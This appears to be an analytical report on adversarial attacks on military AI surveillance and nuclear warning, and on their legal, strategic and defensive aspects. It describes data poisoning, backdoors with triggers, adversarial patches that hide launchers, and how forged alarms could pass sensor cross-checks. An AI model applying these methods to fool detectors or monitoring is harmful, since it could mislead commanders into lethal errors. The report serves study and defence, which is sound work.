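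GenAI.mil offers models from several companies, but this gives only limited protection against false answers. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two analysts who put the same question to different chatbots could therefore easily get the same false answer.

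The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows that this kind of failure can happen without AI or an attacker. The CIA meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the strike killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that July that none of the databases used to validate targets contained the embassy's correct location. Reviewers could therefore check the target against several databases without finding the mistake.

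Agreement among headquarters is therefore a poor test of shared awareness. It is better to trace each report on the map to its origin and count the separate origins that support it. An exercise could also plant one false track in a common feed and record which headquarters reject it and what evidence they used. If only headquarters with their own drone reject it, the others have no real protection against false tracks in that feed.

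### When headquarters have different pictures

Using different sensors and models makes it less likely that everyone is wrong, but it also produces disagreements that somebody has to settle. For example, only some tracking platforms showed the invented tanker *Khat Shekan*. Experts consulted by CNN and cited by the Hindustan Times say that US government organisations use different AI tools under different safety standards and have no common standard for verifying the output.

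Two headquarters can disagree even when they have the same report and both reason correctly. Suppose that an American headquarters reports a launcher at a place where the odds of finding one were 1 to 100. Its detector finds 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm at 0.1% of empty places. For the Americans, who are sure that nobody has tampered with the system, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{0.95}{0.001}=9.5,$$

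a probability of about 90%. An allied headquarters accepts these figures but thinks there is a 10% chance that an opponent controls the system and would make it show a launcher at this place in any case. For the ally, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{0.9\times0.95+0.1}{0.9\times0.001+0.1}\approx0.095,$$

a probability of about 9%. Further reports from the same system will not bring the two together, because an opponent who controls it could falsify those as well. An image from a separate satellite could settle the question, and so could evidence that the system is clean.

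An exercise can test how well two headquarters resolve conflicting information by giving them data that differ in one planted detail. The organisers then measure how long the staffs take to agree and how often they agree on the truth. Speed alone would be misleading, because a junior headquarters can end any disagreement at once by deferring to a senior one.

### When users stop trusting the system

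An opponent can also gain if commanders stop using a system that still works most of the time. Say that 90 out of 100 reports are right, and that a commander acts on a report only if he thinks it is at least 80% likely to be true. If the opponent adds 13 false reports that look like the rest, the share of true ones falls to

$$\frac{90}{113}\approx79.6\% .$$

The commander then ignores all 113 reports, including the 90 true ones. The opponent has made the whole system useless to this commander by falsifying about one report in nine.

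A force may withdraw its software after only a general reduction in accuracy, which Kwik calls "random drop" and considers easier to cause than a particular error. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) gives the fictional example of an army that withdraws all its sentry guns after they shoot villagers because of a pattern on turtle figurines. An opponent might achieve a similar effect without touching any data, by falsely claiming to have poisoned a system.

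Experiments with civilian forecasts suggest that people lose trust in software quickly. In a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. The soldiers who switched off Maven's algorithms may have had better reasons, because the algorithms' accuracy had dropped.

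Distrust helps the attacker most when it exceeds or outlasts the damage. An exercise can test for this by lowering a system's accuracy for a limited time and comparing how often the system is right with how often staff rely on it. If accuracy recovers after a week but staff still ignore half of the correct reports a month later, the opponent has benefited for far longer than the attack lasted.

An opponent cannot easily exploit users' trust in a system and destroy that trust at the same time. If the opponent causes errors often enough to make users abandon the system, those errors will also alert them before the opponent can use the system to hide a launcher.

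### What allies can inspect

NATO has its own version of Maven but owns few sensors, mainly a fleet of radar aircraft and five large surveillance drones. Most of its intelligence comes from member states, and each decides what to release. A member may report a launcher's location but withhold the image, because the image would reveal how sharp its satellite's camera is.

It is unclear from public announcements whether member states can inspect the NATO version's models or training data, or whether those models are the same as the American ones. In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed to making AI traceable and to checking it at NATO or national level, so a member could rely on NATO's checks without doing its own.

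An ally without access to the models could still run its own images through the software, including images of places it knows well. This would show how accurate the software normally is but would probably miss a backdoor, since the images are unlikely to contain the trigger. To search for backdoors, the ally would need the model itself or its training data. Even the Americans may find it hard to trace all the data, because so many companies helped develop Maven. They also have reasons to keep the model secret, since anyone with a copy could use it to compute adversarial patches.

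The false intelligence about Iraq's weapons shows what can happen when an ally receives conclusions without access to the source. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence passed on his claims but largely kept American officers away from him. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that the Pentagon's intelligence agency had circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations before the 2003 invasion. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made them up.

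The damage to trust lasted. In early 2022 the United States and Britain correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion began that French intelligence had thought it unlikely because it would be too damaging to Russia. The Americans had shared many of their conclusions but less about how they had reached them, and European officials later mentioned the faulty intelligence on Iraq as one reason for their doubts. Neither case involved AI, but an ally who receives a symbol on a map without the image or model behind it similarly has little way to judge how the conclusion was reached.

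Allies without satellites of their own have little basis for disagreeing with the American picture, so if it is wrong, they will probably be wrong too.

### Civilian deaths and legal responsibility

A false picture can also lead a commander to strike civilians. An opponent might put a pattern on the roof of a bus that makes the software label the bus a launcher, and an officer might approve the strike without opening the image. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was no real guidance on how human involvement in AI targeting would prevent civilian deaths.

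Kwik asks which side would then have the legal duties of an attacker. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as an act of violence against the other side. Whoever attacks must check that the target is military, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take all feasible precautions. The United States and Iran have signed the treaty but not ratified it, though customary law contains similar rules.

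Deceiving an enemy is generally a lawful ruse, like camouflage. A printed pattern isn't violent in itself, so Kwik looks at what the person who used it intended and what harm they could foresee. The table applies this framework to software that detects launchers.

| Opponent's aim | Example | Is the opponent attacking, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the user strike its own forces | The user's own lorry gets the label "launcher" | Yes |
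| Make the user strike civilians | A bus gets the label "launcher" | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Make the user waste its strikes | Many objects get the label, whatever they are | Yes, if the opponent can foresee that people or property will suffer |
| Hide the opponent's own forces | A real launcher gets no label | Usually not, though it is arguable if the effect on military operations is severe |
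| Make the software less accurate | The software makes random errors | It depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The third row is controversial. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict by a group of experts, shifts responsibility from a weapon's user to an opponent who intends the weapon to strike indiscriminately. It suggests that the user remains responsible if the opponent merely foresees this. Kwik would shift responsibility in both cases, because the user often cannot detect the manipulation in time.

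Kwik mentions false reports that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, presumably to draw bombs away from military targets, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. If the British could foresee the civilian deaths, Kwik's reasoning would give them some of an attacker's duties. William Boothby, a legal scholar whose work Kwik discusses, would leave those duties with the Germans. He would call the British act a "parry", which turns violence away from its target without choosing a new one.

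Kwik thinks ordinary data poisoning is less likely to count as an attack, because the poisoner may not know when, where or how the other side will use the model. A backdoor is the most likely to count, because the attacker decides when to show the trigger.

Even if the opponent is legally the attacker, the user must still monitor its software and make it as resistant to manipulation as it can, though Kwik limits this duty to manipulation that the user could foresee and identify. A commander who skipped an available check would therefore find it hard to blame the opponent. American forces have an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but that it is unclear whether the command began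 vetting them.

Intelligence software raises a further difficulty because a person sees the false output and then decides whether to strike. In the Lieber Institute article, Kwik leaves open how much the law should consider whether it was reasonable for that person to follow the software's advice, and whether the opponent could foresee that they would follow it. Kwik is helping to draft a manual on AI and the law of war, a project due to run until 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*.

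Proving any of this after a strike would be hard. Kwik suggests inferring the opponent's intent from technical evidence, such as a backdoor with a precise trigger, but notes that probably only the system's user can examine it. The side that fired the missile would control most of the evidence about whether someone had tricked its system. It would have a motive to report an attack when its software had simply failed, and outsiders could not easily check.

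The state may owe compensation even if no individual has committed a crime. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains that, under rules the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation. But if a commander took every feasible precaution and the deception still worked, the commander's state may have breached no obligation. If the deception also counted as a lawful ruse, the victims would have no legal claim against either side. A state can pay anyway, as the United States did after the embassy bombing. It paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the building.

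Deception can endanger civilians even when it prevents a strike. An opponent might make surveillance software show dozens of civilians around a military building so that the other side cancels its attack. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because no real civilians are in danger there. But once commanders discover the trick, they may doubt the software the next time it shows civilians, even if those civilians are real.

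### Would commanders be better off without AI?

Opponents deceived commanders long before AI. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, Yugoslav troops put out decoy tanks. NATO concluded that its aircraft had hit 93 real ones, but *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO argued that the Yugoslav army had removed others. A force that gave up AI would also face opponents who kept it. Bresnick and Probasco cite reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Schuler describes an Iran-linked user who used Anthropic's Claude to help build software for tracking US naval forces from public information.

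An attack also need not cancel the whole advantage that software has over people. Suppose that a road has a 20% chance of having a launcher beside it. Without software, staff can look at only a tenth of the images and notice 80% of the launchers in them, so they have an 8% chance of finding it. Software finds 95% of launchers normally and 50% under attack. If a search with detection rate $d$ finds nothing, the chance that a launcher is there anyway is

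$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d)+0.8}.$$

| Search | Launchers found | Risk the commander believes remains | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without software | 8% | 19% | 19% |
| Software, no attack | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Software under attack, unnoticed | 50% | 1% | 11% |

Even when the software is under attack, a road on which it has found nothing is safer than one that the staff have barely searched. But the actual risk is nine times what the commander believes. If he would send a convoy at a risk of 1% but not at 11%, the attack will lead him to send it down a road he would have avoided without the software.

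A commander who knew that the software might find only half the launchers could allow for that and still benefit from using it. To do that, he would need to know how well the software performs under attack, and no such figure is public for Maven.

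## Nuclear warning and crises between states

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons depends on surveillance but may have only minutes to check it. No government has publicly reported an adversarial attack on a nuclear warning system. The closest evidence comes from Cold War false alarms, which all had accidental causes.

### What a leader learns before deciding

Tactical warning is notice that missiles are already in flight. The American system works in two steps, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote for their fellow senators. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. A fault that imitates a hot motor should not also produce a radar echo, so each kind of sensor checks the other. In 1980 the warnings went to four command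 posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine might have taken much less.

Strategic warning covers preparations for an attack. Analysts look for mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, submarines putting to sea, unusual radio traffic and leaders moving to bunkers. These signs can build up over days, and analysts find them in the same satellite images, intercepts and documents that they use for other intelligence. AI analysis can therefore inform a nuclear decision even if no one has connected a model to a weapon. Governments disclose little about how much they use AI in strategic warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would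 help people make nuclear decisions but must never make them.

Cotton's rule protects the final choice but not the information behind it. A president hears how many missiles are coming and how sure the officers are, and has no time to check the sensor data. This is why Danks used nuclear weapons as the extreme case in his argument about unmonitored surveillance software.

The Soviet Perimetr system shows that requiring a human decision may add little protection against a mistaken nuclear launch. Geist and Lohn (2018) write in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that the Soviet Union reportedly considered launching its surviving missiles automatically if the system lost contact with the country's leaders, but chose a version that passed the decision to officers in the field. Cut off from Moscow, those officers would have had little besides the system's instruments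 to use in judging whether a war had begun.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. GAO, the congressional audit office, confirmed in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system by mistake. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Alarms also sounded at several sites (UPI, 2019), so the warning did not look like a local fault. Officers found the error by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launch.

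NORAD took three minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or eight minutes, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Eight minutes is more than a quarter of a land-based missile's flight time and could be most of a submarine-launched missile's.

In 1980 a faulty chip caused three false alarms in two weeks. According to *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter, the first lasted six seconds and the second, on 3 June, about 30 minutes. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

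At 2:26 on the morning of 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, for three reasons:

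- The sensors themselves had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts saw different numbers.

These officers had a lot of practice. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four cases reached the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. The computer errors caused two of these, and a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch caused the other two. No case reached the third level, which would have brought in the president.

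On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but real missiles might not have come into their view yet. Investigators traced the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

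Geist and Lohn mention the 1983 alarm as a reason to use AI, since better software might make warning more reliable. A model trained on many images of sunlit clouds might well have rejected that alarm. This would have prevented an accidental error, but it would not show how the model would handle one that an adversary caused deliberately.

### A false alarm designed to pass the checks

Someone trying to deceive the command posts would avoid two of the three signs that exposed the 1980 error by choosing plausible numbers and sending the same ones to every post. The 1979 test data already met both conditions, because people had written it to resemble an attack. Petrov's reasoning is also public, so a forger would know to invent more than five missiles.

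That leaves the check against the sensors, which is very strong against accidents. Suppose that satellites and radars each produce one convincing false alarm a year, at unrelated times, and that each alarm lasts ten minutes. The expected number of overlaps a year is

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2(T_1+T_2)=1\times1\times\frac{20}{525{,}600}\approx0.00004,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of alarms a year and $T$ is their length as a fraction of a year. That is one overlap in about 26,000 years. An attacker, however, would arrange for the alarms to overlap, so this figure offers no protection against him. He would be held back only by the difficulty of deceiving both kinds of sensor.

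An attacker would find it extremely hard to fake a missile attack from outside the warning system. He would have to imitate the heat of many rocket motors to fool the satellites, then send false echoes to several radars, each timed to match a missile on the same path. Tampering with the computers would be more practical, though some of the repairs made after 1980 would make that harder too. NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to other posts, and the test message no longer used the format of an attack warning. SAC's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' own data before alerting the crews, at least under most conditions.

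AI could weaken the separation between satellite and radar warning. Geist and Lohn point out that nobody has real training data from a nuclear exchange, so developers would have to use simulations and exercises. If the satellite and radar software were trained on the same simulated attacks, someone who poisoned the simulation could give both models the same fault. The models' errors would then no longer be independent, even though the sensors rely on different physics.

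An attacker might also want officers to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. An opponent could cause obvious false alarms for weeks, until officers saw another one as routine. Repairs might not help quickly. After 3 June, NORAD changed its software to recognise the fault, but the software did not immediately identify it when it returned on 6 June. Geist and Lohn describe a more direct method, in which a pattern of launches and trajectories leads an AI system to classify incoming missiles as harmless.

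### Who would gain from a false attack

A nuclear-armed state has little reason to make a rival believe that it has launched missiles, because the rival may launch real ones in return. Even a small chance of that outweighs almost any advantage from confusing the rival's officers. A state is more likely to fake strength. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same bombers past Western observers more than once, and American estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet rose. False images of launchers leaving their garrisons could likewise make a threat look serious, but in a crisis they might lead the rival to attack before the launchers could fire.

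A third party does not share this restraint, because the retaliation would fall on someone else. In November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. American diplomats helped establish that the Indian minister had not made the threat.

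The hoax reached a president through a phone call and a convincing impersonation, without involving any warning sensor. A militant group could hardly create 1,400 false missiles on NORAD's screens, but it could much more easily plant false reports of mobilisation where an intelligence agency's language model would find them, as with the cargo of the Chinese ship. Such reports would probably not start a nuclear war by themselves, but they could lead a government to raise its alert level, and its rival's satellites would then correctly detect real preparations for war.

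### Hiding mobile missiles

States have a strong reason to hide their own missiles. Deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, and a rival that could find and destroy every launcher might be tempted to strike first. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers to prevent this. According to Geist and Lohn, both appear to believe that the United States wants to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Methods that keep a detector from recognizing launchers could restore their confidence that they could retaliate.

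Geist and Lohn differ most from Danks on how damage to a side's situational awareness affects stability. In IEEE Spectrum, Danks treats such damage as a danger. Geist and Lohn accept that opponents can inflict it, but note that accurate knowledge of a rival's launchers can itself be dangerous. Their study draws on three workshops in 2017 with about 50 participants. A group of mainly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track launchers well enough to undermine retaliation. A second group, which included an expert on generating fake data, replied that states could use adversarial attacks to prevent this. These were experts' judgements about 2040, and nobody tested them on real launchers.

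RAND had also modelled how hard it is to hit a launcher after finding it. If the launcher can drive at speed $v$ for $t$ minutes before the weapon arrives, and each weapon destroys everything within a distance $r$, the attacker needs at least

$$N\ge\left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

weapons to cover everywhere it could be. At 40 kilometres an hour a launcher covers 6.7 kilometres in ten minutes, so weapons with a radius of 4 kilometres would require $N\ge2.8$, or at least three. RAND's own model likewise gave three large warheads, or five smaller ones, for a ten-minute flight. Halving the time cuts the area to a quarter, and one weapon may then be enough. Better detection software therefore threatens launchers most when a rival also has weapons close to them.

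The sceptics in the workshops, whom Geist and Lohn call "Complacents", doubted that even advanced AI could collect enough data or tell real launchers from decoys. Winter-Levy and Lalwani made a related case in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, arguing that AI is unlikely to end mutual deterrence soon because an attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at almost the same time. A rough calculation supports them. To have an even chance of finding all of 100 launchers, assuming independent searches, an attacker must find each one with a probability of

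$$0.5^{1/100}\approx99.3\% .$$

Software has improved greatly since 2017, but much of the difficulty of finding launchers comes from clouds, gaps between satellite passes and the launchers' movement. The calculation is weakest in assuming that each launcher is detected independently of the others. If every launcher relies on the same printed pattern and the rival learns to recognise it, the rival may be able to detect all 100 at once.

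Hiding missile launchers makes a crisis safer only if both sides know that the method works. Suppose that a rival's software normally finds 95 of 100 launchers and that a new method of hiding reduces this to 50. If the rival does not notice, it still expects only five to survive a first strike, so the 45 extra survivors do nothing to deter it. The side that hides its launchers cannot test the method against the rival's secret software. If it doubts the method, it may fall back on launching as soon as its sensors report an attack, which makes any false alarm more dangerous. Geist and Lohn think that Russian worries about mobile missiles have already contributed to such a policy.

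If the rival notices that the launchers have disappeared from view, it has to decide why. Suppose they disappear on 90% of days when their owner is preparing for war. The table shows how likely it is that the owner is preparing for war when they disappear, depending on how often they disappear on other days.

| Chance of war preparations beforehand | Launchers vanish on 5% of other days | Launchers vanish on 50% of other days |
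|---|---|---|
| 1%, in ordinary times | 15% | 2% |
| 20%, in a crisis | 82% | 31% |

A state that always hides its launchers alarms its rival much less than one that suddenly hides them in a crisis. Constant hiding also gives the rival more chances to learn how the method works. A new method saved for a crisis would therefore be the most effective and the most alarming.

Geist and Lohn's participants agreed that the most dangerous period comes just after AI makes something new possible, when people do not yet know its limits. A force that has tracked launchers with software for only a few months may not know whether a sudden gap in the tracking comes from bad weather, deception or dispersal for war. But experts still have few detailed accounts of how an AI error would lead to war, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree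 on human control of military SI* in November 2026. He was asking for that work to be done, and he takes the danger seriously, since he expects fatal AI mistakes to happen repeatedly.

### What rivals need to see in common

Rival states need to agree on a few facts, such as whether launchers have left their bases, whether both sides are keeping to an arms-control treaty, and whether a large troop movement is an exercise. They do not need a common operational picture, and each has good reasons to hide some of its forces.

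Arms-control treaties have long protected some of this visibility. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, banned interference with the other side's monitoring satellites and most concealment that would hinder verification, though it allowed some cover at missile bases. A pattern that hid a launcher from verification software might have violated that ban, even if a person could still see the launcher. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Its inspections, which had already stopped in 2020, had let officials check some satellite findings by counting in person at a base, without relying on software that a printed pattern could fool.

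If an agreement to limit launchers has no inspections, doubts about imagery can damage it. Decoys can make a compliant state appear to have too many launchers, and a state that exceeds the limit can appear compliant by hiding some. A state caught cheating can also claim that the photograph is AI-generated, and the accuser may be unable to prove otherwise without revealing what its satellite can do. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep certain weapons away from mobile launchers. This could reduce the danger of a surprise attack, but each side would need images it trusted to check that the other was complying.

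Exercises are even harder to interpret, because they may look just like preparation for war. In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of war, but an official review in 1990 judged that their fear had been genuine. Historians still disagree, and correct images of the aircraft could not settle what Soviet leaders believed.

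From 1981, Moscow ordered Soviet intelligence officers abroad to report signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that the officers sent alarming reports they did not believe because headquarters wanted them. An AI system that counts such signs would be open to the same distortion if the people or websites supplying them knew which signs it counted.

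One remedy would be to share the software with a rival. Geist and Lohn discuss sharing an AI system that advises on escalation, so that each side can see what would alarm the other. They acknowledge that the rival could then do anything short of triggering a warning, or try to subvert the system. Sharing a model that finds launchers would also give the rival what it needs for a white-box attack.

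### What governments have agreed

The United States, Britain and France came closest to a commitment on nuclear warning in 2022, when they promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include the analysis of satellite images. But the statement does not define which actions are critical or what a person has to check, so an officer who passes on a model's result without opening the image might still comply.

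In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House's wording covered only the decision to use them, which left both countries free to use AI in warning and surveillance.

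Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that a human must be involved before any major military operation, nuclear or not, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even as Bessent described it, the rule covers who launches an operation but not the information that person receives.

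The two presidents and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on 19 November. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI or warning systems. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The leaders set no date for the talks.

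The United States and China announced a separate channel for AI incidents in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Bessent said in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. No public statement defines a serious incident.

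Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the planned channel to cover software that escapes control or causes visible harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into another country's computers could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also included deliberate attacks using AI, and said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

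A hidden launcher or a poisoned detector fits these examples poorly, because it may cause no visible harm and the victim may not know about it. A government that did find out would hesitate to tell a rival it suspected, because the message would confirm that the deception had worked. The channel would be more useful if a third party were responsible, as in 2008, when India and Pakistan both had an interest in exposing the hoax.

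A working group of American and Chinese military officers on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a report by the *South China Morning Post*. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, so a new one might also close when tension rises.

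A denial sent over an open line is still not believable, because a government preparing to attack would also deny it. Its rival will learn more from actions that are hard to fake, such as driving launchers back to their garrison in view of several satellites. The message must also reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. As of 17 November 2026, no public statement had explained who would staff the new AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

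## Defences and what they cost

A defender can train the software to resist attacks, hide how it works, protect its data or check its results against other evidence. Each of these lowers everyday accuracy, requires more training data or takes staff time, whether or not anyone attacks.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while it learns. At each step, the program searches for the change $\delta$ that would hurt the model most, then adjusts the model's settings $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

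$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training protects against changes like those used in the training but often fails against others. It is slow, because each training step needs its own search for changes that fool the model, and it usually makes the model worse at unaltered images. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on unaltered images fell by up to 20%, and a detector whose precision fell by 36%.

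ARMOR was developed to protect a car detector with only 780 labelled training images. Adversarial training was so unstable on this little data that it was dropped from the comparison. ARMOR blacks out everything outside the labellers' boxes around the cars and puts squares of random colours on the cars themselves. This trains the detector to rely on the car and ignore a sheet on its roof. The last phase mixes the unmasked images back in, because before that phase the detector reported many cars that were not there.

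The table gives the average objectness score of the cars. Below 0.5, the software usually does not report a car.

| Detector | No patch | Digital patch, attacker unaware of the defence | Digital patch computed against the defence | Printed patch, attacker unaware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
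| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

ARMOR lowers scores on clean images by only 0.04, but the averages don't show some of its failures. Under the patch computed against it, scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they were roughly normally distributed, about 27% of the cars would score below 0.5. The team also tried other ways of computing the patch, and the most effective one lowered ARMOR's average to 0.48. On images with motion blur and no patch, ARMOR scored 0.65 and the fine-tuned detector 0.95, which matters for a camera on a moving aircraft.

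The main test was also small. It used 63 images from a fixed camera above one street, and the training images came from the same camera. The test therefore doesn't show how well ARMOR would work on satellite images of places that weren't in its training data.

Whether such a defence is worth its cost depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an ordinary detector finds 95% of launchers normally and 50% under attack, while a hardened one finds 90% and 80%. If a share $q$ of the launchers use the attack, the hardened detector finds more of them when

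$$90-10q>95-45q,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\tfrac{1}{7}.$$

In peacetime, the ordinary detector will probably outperform the hardened one in every comparison. A force that expects attacks only in war could keep the hardened detector ready and switch to it in a crisis, but its staff would then be relying on software they had hardly used.

Some defences instead look for the patch and black it out before detection. When Wang and colleagues tested one such defence, PAD, the average score under a patch computed without knowledge of the defence was still only 0.48. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) found that PAD often missed patches in driving scenes with a higher resolution than its training images, and sometimes blacked out buildings. NAPGuard, another patch finder, lost half its precision on such images.

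### Guarantees and their limits

An opponent can design a new attack around any defence that has only passed tests. Certified robustness is a guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same for every change below a stated size, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. The usual method, which *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies to recognising types of radio signal, is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer appears in at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, no change smaller than

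$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $R$ is the length of the change when one treats all the pixel changes as a single vector.

The guarantee suits faint changes spread over a whole image, but not patches. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. A patch 20 pixels square that changes each of its three colour values by 0.5 has a length of

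$$0.5\times\sqrt{20\times20\times3}\approx17.3,$$

about 15 times too large. The method is also expensive. According to Wang and colleagues, it needs thousands of runs per frame, so the million tiles of the earlier example would take at least a billion runs a day.

Noise also degrades the images. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) reports tests on radar images in which an unprotected classifier had 90% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a strong attack. Light noise raised accuracy on clean images to 99%, but accuracy under the same attack stayed at 0%. With five times as much noise, accuracy fell to 29% on clean images and rose to 11% under attack.

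The paper's own method uses a generative model to redraw the vehicle as the radar would see it from other angles, then classifies the redrawn images. In its best setting, it was right about 94% of the time, with or without the strong attack. That accuracy was measured against known attacks, so it doesn't guarantee the same result against new ones. The method also needs a generator that can draw each vehicle from many directions, which a defender may lack for an opponent's newest launcher.

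Guarantees against patches rely on masks. The software covers one part of the image after another and runs the model on each masked copy. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is, and the attacker cannot influence the model's answer for that copy. In certified detection, the software raises an alarm if the model's answers differ between copies. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier methods could give no guarantee for an image that the model already misclassified, or whose masked copies received different labels, and proposes a method that covers some of these images.

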